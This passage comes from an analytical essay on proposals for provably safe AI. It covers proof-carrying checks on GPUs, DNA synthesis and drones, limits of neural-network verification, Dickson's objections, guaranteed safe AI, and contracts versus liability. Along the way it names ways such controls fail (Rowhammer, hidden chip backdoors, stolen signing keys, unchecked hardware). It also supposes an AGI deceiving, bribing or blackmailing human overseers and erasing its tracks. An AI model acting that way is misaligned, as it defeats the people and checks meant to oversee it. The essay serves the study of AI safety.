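| Stage | Required check | What somebody would have to specify |
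|---|---|---|
| Designing the virus | The design AI produces only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans | Which biological designs harm people |
| Running the design AI | GPUs run only certified programs | What a program must satisfy to get a certificate |
| Buying the GPUs | Factories sell only chips with provable safety checks | Which checks a chip must contain |
| Making the DNA | The synthesis machine requires a proof of safety | Which sequences it may make |
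| Releasing the virus | The drone requires a proof before it flies | Where it may fly and what it may carry |
| Spreading the message | Accounts require proof that a human is behind them | What counts as a human user |

These specifications differ greatly in difficulty. A GPU can verify a program's certificate by checking its signature, but somebody still has to decide which programs should get certificates. A drone can compare its position with a map, but it may be unable to tell a tank of pesticide from a tank of virus. Proof that a human runs an account doesn't show that the human wrote the posts. Deciding which biological designs harm people is an unsolved scientific problem.

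The attack fails if any one of the checks works, so they don't all have to be perfect. If each of the six had only a 20% chance of stopping the group, and the chances were independent, the overall chance would be

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%.

In practice, one fault could defeat several checks. For example, a stolen signing key might let the group certify both its design program and its DNA order.

### Four premises

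The case for controlling a superhuman AI this way rests on four premises:

1. No intelligence can prove a false statement.
2. Checking a proof is cheap and reliable.
3. An AI's computations harm people only when they lead to actions in the world.
4. People can put a check in front of every dangerous action.

With a sound checker and consistent axioms, even a superhuman AI can't prove a falsehood. But a proof about a device applies only to a model of it, and a capable attacker may find something the model leaves out. Omohundro's example is Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory cells by repeatedly accessing nearby ones. A program might come with a valid proof that it never writes to a protected address, and still change what is stored there. He proposes modeling the electrical effect, identifying every dangerous access pattern, and having AI tools rewrite programs to avoid them. This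 could stop Rowhammer, but not an attack that uses an effect nobody has discovered.

**The difficulty of checking.** The premise that proofs are easy to check is well supported for the logic itself, as MetaMath's short checker showed. Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* adds that cryptographic methods can compress a long proof into a short certificate. It is much harder to establish that the proof describes the actual machine. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) points out that a DNA synthesis machine could have a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect that its proof doesn't mention. Finding out might mean taking the machine apart, and giving inspectors that much access creates new security risks. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise the danger and cite an attack in which a hidden capacitor on a chip charges whenever a rare instruction runs, and eventually opens a backdoor.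 They propose protected manufacturing and chips that are easier to inspect.

**Harm through actions.** An AI can do harm only through its actions if speaking counts as an action. An AI that only answers questions might still persuade a laboratory worker to make the virus. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGIs to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail, so an AI's messages would need a check too, and that would require a formal definition of manipulation.

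**A check on every action** is the weakest premise, because it requires complete mediation on a global scale. A terrorist group needs only one synthesis machine that runs without a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to GPUs and the factories that make them. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), one reader estimated that replacing so much infrastructure would take at least five to ten years of work on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI to help. Omohundro replied that AI would do most of the work.

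Partial adoption would still help protect particular targets. If a nuclear weapon's controls require a valid proof, every attacker must supply one, even one who uses uncontrolled chips. Restraining AI itself is harder, because uncontrolled chips can still run dangerous models.

### Is it the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that their approach is probably the only way to avoid the existential risk from AGI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may find.

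For a finite system with a complete formal description, this is correct. If the property holds, one could prove it by checking every state. But that proof may be far too long to write down. A device with just 300 bits of memory has

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

possible states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A system for which nobody can find a proof may therefore be perfectly safe. And if the description leaves out part of the world, a proof may be missing only because the description is incomplete. The argument shows that we can't be certain without a proof, which is a good reason to want one but doesn't rule out other ways of making AI safe enough.

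### Why the deployed systems might not be neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems with proofs will generally be ordinary programs rather than neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the knowledge and algorithms that these programs use. They argue that the strength of neural networks is in learning, because training can improve a network through many small adjustments to its weights, which is not possible with ordinary code. Once a network has learned a good algorithm, they think ordinary code could run it just as efficiently.

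An AI could write that code directly, or a second AI could study the trained network and extract the algorithm. The second approach is part of *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks work internally. In a small example Tegmark describes, an automatic tool turned what a network had learned about adding numbers into a Python program. Dafny then verified that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

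Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition also has a short, exact definition, so it was clear what to prove. There is no such definition of a good medical diagnosis or a helpful reply, so even if a program for these tasks were perfectly readable, it would be unclear what to prove about it.

In the discussion of the project list, Omohundro argued that nobody needs to predict what a complex network will do, because an AI should act in a dangerous setting only if it supplies a program or control policy along with a proof that it is safe. One reader replied that requiring this for every potentially dangerous use would make AI "cripplingly uncompetitive".

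Proof-carrying contracts avoid part of this problem, because the neural network stays in use and only its tool calls need proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise say that even an inscrutable AI could be required to supply proofs for the actions it recommends.

### What verifiers can prove about a neural network

Researchers can also try to prove things about a network directly. A common target is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the answer. For a classifier *f*, an input *x* and a tolerance *ε*, the statement is

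for all *x*′, if ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*, then *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*).

For example, if *x* is a photograph of a stop sign, the proof might show that no slight change in the brightness of its pixels makes the network see a different sign. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* lists two other common targets. One is a limit *L* on how strongly the output responds to the input:

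‖*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ *L*‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖.

The other is *reachability*, which asks which outputs are possible from a given set of inputs.

A simple way to prove such statements is to replace each number in the calculation with a range that must contain it. The resulting range is guaranteed to contain the true result but may be much too wide. In Omohundro's example, *x* lies between 0 and 1, so *x* − *x* is always 0, but a method that treats the two occurrences of *x* separately gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors can accumulate. If each layer of a network doubled the width of the range, 100 layers would multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

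One reader argued that for Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model with 405 billion parameters, the ranges would be too wide to mean anything. Omohundro replied that better methods track how variables depend on each other or split the inputs into smaller ranges, and that AI provers could find tighter limits. The reader agreed that this helps, but pointed out that tracking every dependency takes exponential time.

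Verifiers have handled some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but these are tiny compared with Llama 3.1. Longterm Wiki, an unsigned online reference, also says that the largest verified networks are orders of magnitude smaller than the leading AI models, and that only limited properties, such as local robustness, have been proved. Verifying larger networks wouldn't be enough by itself, because a proof about one photograph doesn't cover the next one, and nobody has a formula for "never helps anyone build a weapon".

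### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Dickson accepts that formal verification works for software but doubts that it can provide strong guarantees about the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal faults. The check didn't show that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. If verification removed all of that risk, the failure rate would fall only from 50% to 40%.

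**Incomplete models.** Dickson argues that nobody can model the most serious threats precisely enough. He says that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

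Omohundro replies that a proof doesn't need a simulation, because it can set limits on what a system does without predicting its exact behaviour. He gives the example of a weight on a spring. Let *m* be its mass, *v* its speed, *x* its distance from the rest position and *k* the stiffness of the spring. Without friction or outside forces, the energy

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

stays constant. Since ½*mv*² can't be negative, ½*kx*² can't exceed *E*, and therefore

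|*x*| ≤ √(2*E*/*k*).

With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its rest position. We can know this without calculating where the weight is at any moment.

This is a good answer for machines with known limits, but nobody knows a similar law that keeps a new virus harmless. The spring's limit also fails if somebody pushes the weight, so the model has to include everything an attacker could do. Omohundro agrees that formal models must cover such attacks. For example, an engineer's model of a steel beam no longer applies if an attacker has secretly weakened the steel.

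**Uncertain starting conditions.** A precise prediction also needs detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson cites a Google project that produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about one-millionth of a human brain. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Limits reduce this problem, since the spring's owner needs to know only that the energy is at most 1 joule, not where the weight started. But limits help only when a few measurements can rule out the harm.

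**Harms without a definition.** A real photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where a user will post an answer. Dickson therefore doubts that anyone could formally define misinformation. Tegmark and Omohundro don't offer such a definition, but propose starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as blocking computer logins without valid credentials.

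One reader thought Dickson was attacking a stronger proposal than the real one. A synthesis machine doesn't need a complete theory of harm if its contract only has to rule out certain known pathogens. Such a contract is much more realistic, but it wouldn't cover a new virus. The machine could instead accept only sequences signed by a government database or a research committee. It would then refuse unknown viruses, along with the sequences needed for much legitimate new research, until somebody approved them. The contract would guarantee that the machine makes only approved sequences, but people would still have to judge which ones are safe.

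**Help from AI.** Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems, so the recent progress described in the previous section doesn't answer his objection. He doubted that AI would solve the modelling problems in time. Human experts have spent millions of hours on them, and he saw no reason an AGI with a human expert's abilities would quickly do much better. If it takes a superhuman AI to build the safeguards, they would arrive after the danger. Omohundro replies that we can decide now what the safeguards should do, so that AI tools can build them as soon as the tools are good enough.

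### Guaranteed safe AI

A larger group that included Omohundro described a broader approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024). It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a *specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

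The travel contract is a small example. Its tool models are the world model, its clauses are the specification, and the Airlock's proof checker is the verifier.

The guarantee can also be a probability. Write *M* for the world model and *δ* for the largest acceptable risk. The verifier then has to establish that

Pr[the AI violates the specification, according to *M*] ≤ *δ*.

This allows for uncertainty inside the model, but not for a model that is wrong. Suppose *δ* is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out a way to cause harm. The real risk could then be slightly over 1%, about 10,000 times the certified figure.

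Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers overstate what it can do. He declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the discussion of the project list, he challenged supporters to write a world model and specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on making DNA synthesis safer.

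Hatfield-Dodds also bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 over one of the listed projects, a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. He wins if nobody has produced a formally verified design and built at least three such locks by the end of 2026. If somebody has, experts get until the end of 2027 to try to pick one. The supporter later put the chance of meeting the first deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the first six months.

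A lock is a good test because it is small, but the proof still has to cover a physical object and a determined attacker. Even for a lock, the two sides had to discuss what counts as picking. A missed deadline would mean that a simple demonstration, which could have supported much larger claims, was still missing. It wouldn't show that such a lock is impossible, since perhaps nobody tried to make one.

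### Contracts instead of liability

*Regulating AGI* makes a legal case for provable contracts. Omohundro argues that liability can regulate today's AI but will fail for AGI, because victims must find out who caused the harm. An AGI could break into computers, erase the records of what it did and make an attack appear to come from someone else. Open models make this problem worse because anyone can modify a copy on consumer hardware, and Meta reports over a billion downloads of its Llama models.

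Some invented numbers show why this weakens deterrence. Suppose an AI system may cause 10 million euros of damage, and its operator could prevent this for 500,000 euros. If a court would certainly identify the operator, prevention is much cheaper than paying compensation. If the chance of identification is 1%, the expected compensation is only

0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 euros,

so an operator who cares only about money would not pay for prevention.

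As a partial remedy, Omohundro proposes requiring signed records of where each model and its outputs came from. Websites, cloud companies and drone makers could refuse anything without such a record. This would help courts identify those responsible, but only on systems that require the records.

He therefore prefers provable contracts, which work even if nobody can identify who is behind an action. He also rejects the common proposal to have a person approve an AI's decisions, because people are too slow and an AGI could deceive, bribe or blackmail them. Instead, he wants people to write the rules in advance and have machines enforce them.

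This is a good argument for prevention where a precise rule exists and the protected device can enforce it, but a less convincing one for giving up liability. An anonymous attacker can avoid lawsuits, but can also avoid provable contracts by using hardware that doesn't check for proofs. Contracts will also have gaps, and developers have less reason to look for those gaps if nobody has to pay for the resulting harm. Provable contracts also rely on liability for some of their assumptions. The payment provider in the family's contract promises to respect its spending limits, and one of its main reasons to keep that promise is that it might have to pay compensation if it doesn't. Omohundro himself says that provable contracts must work together with the legal system.
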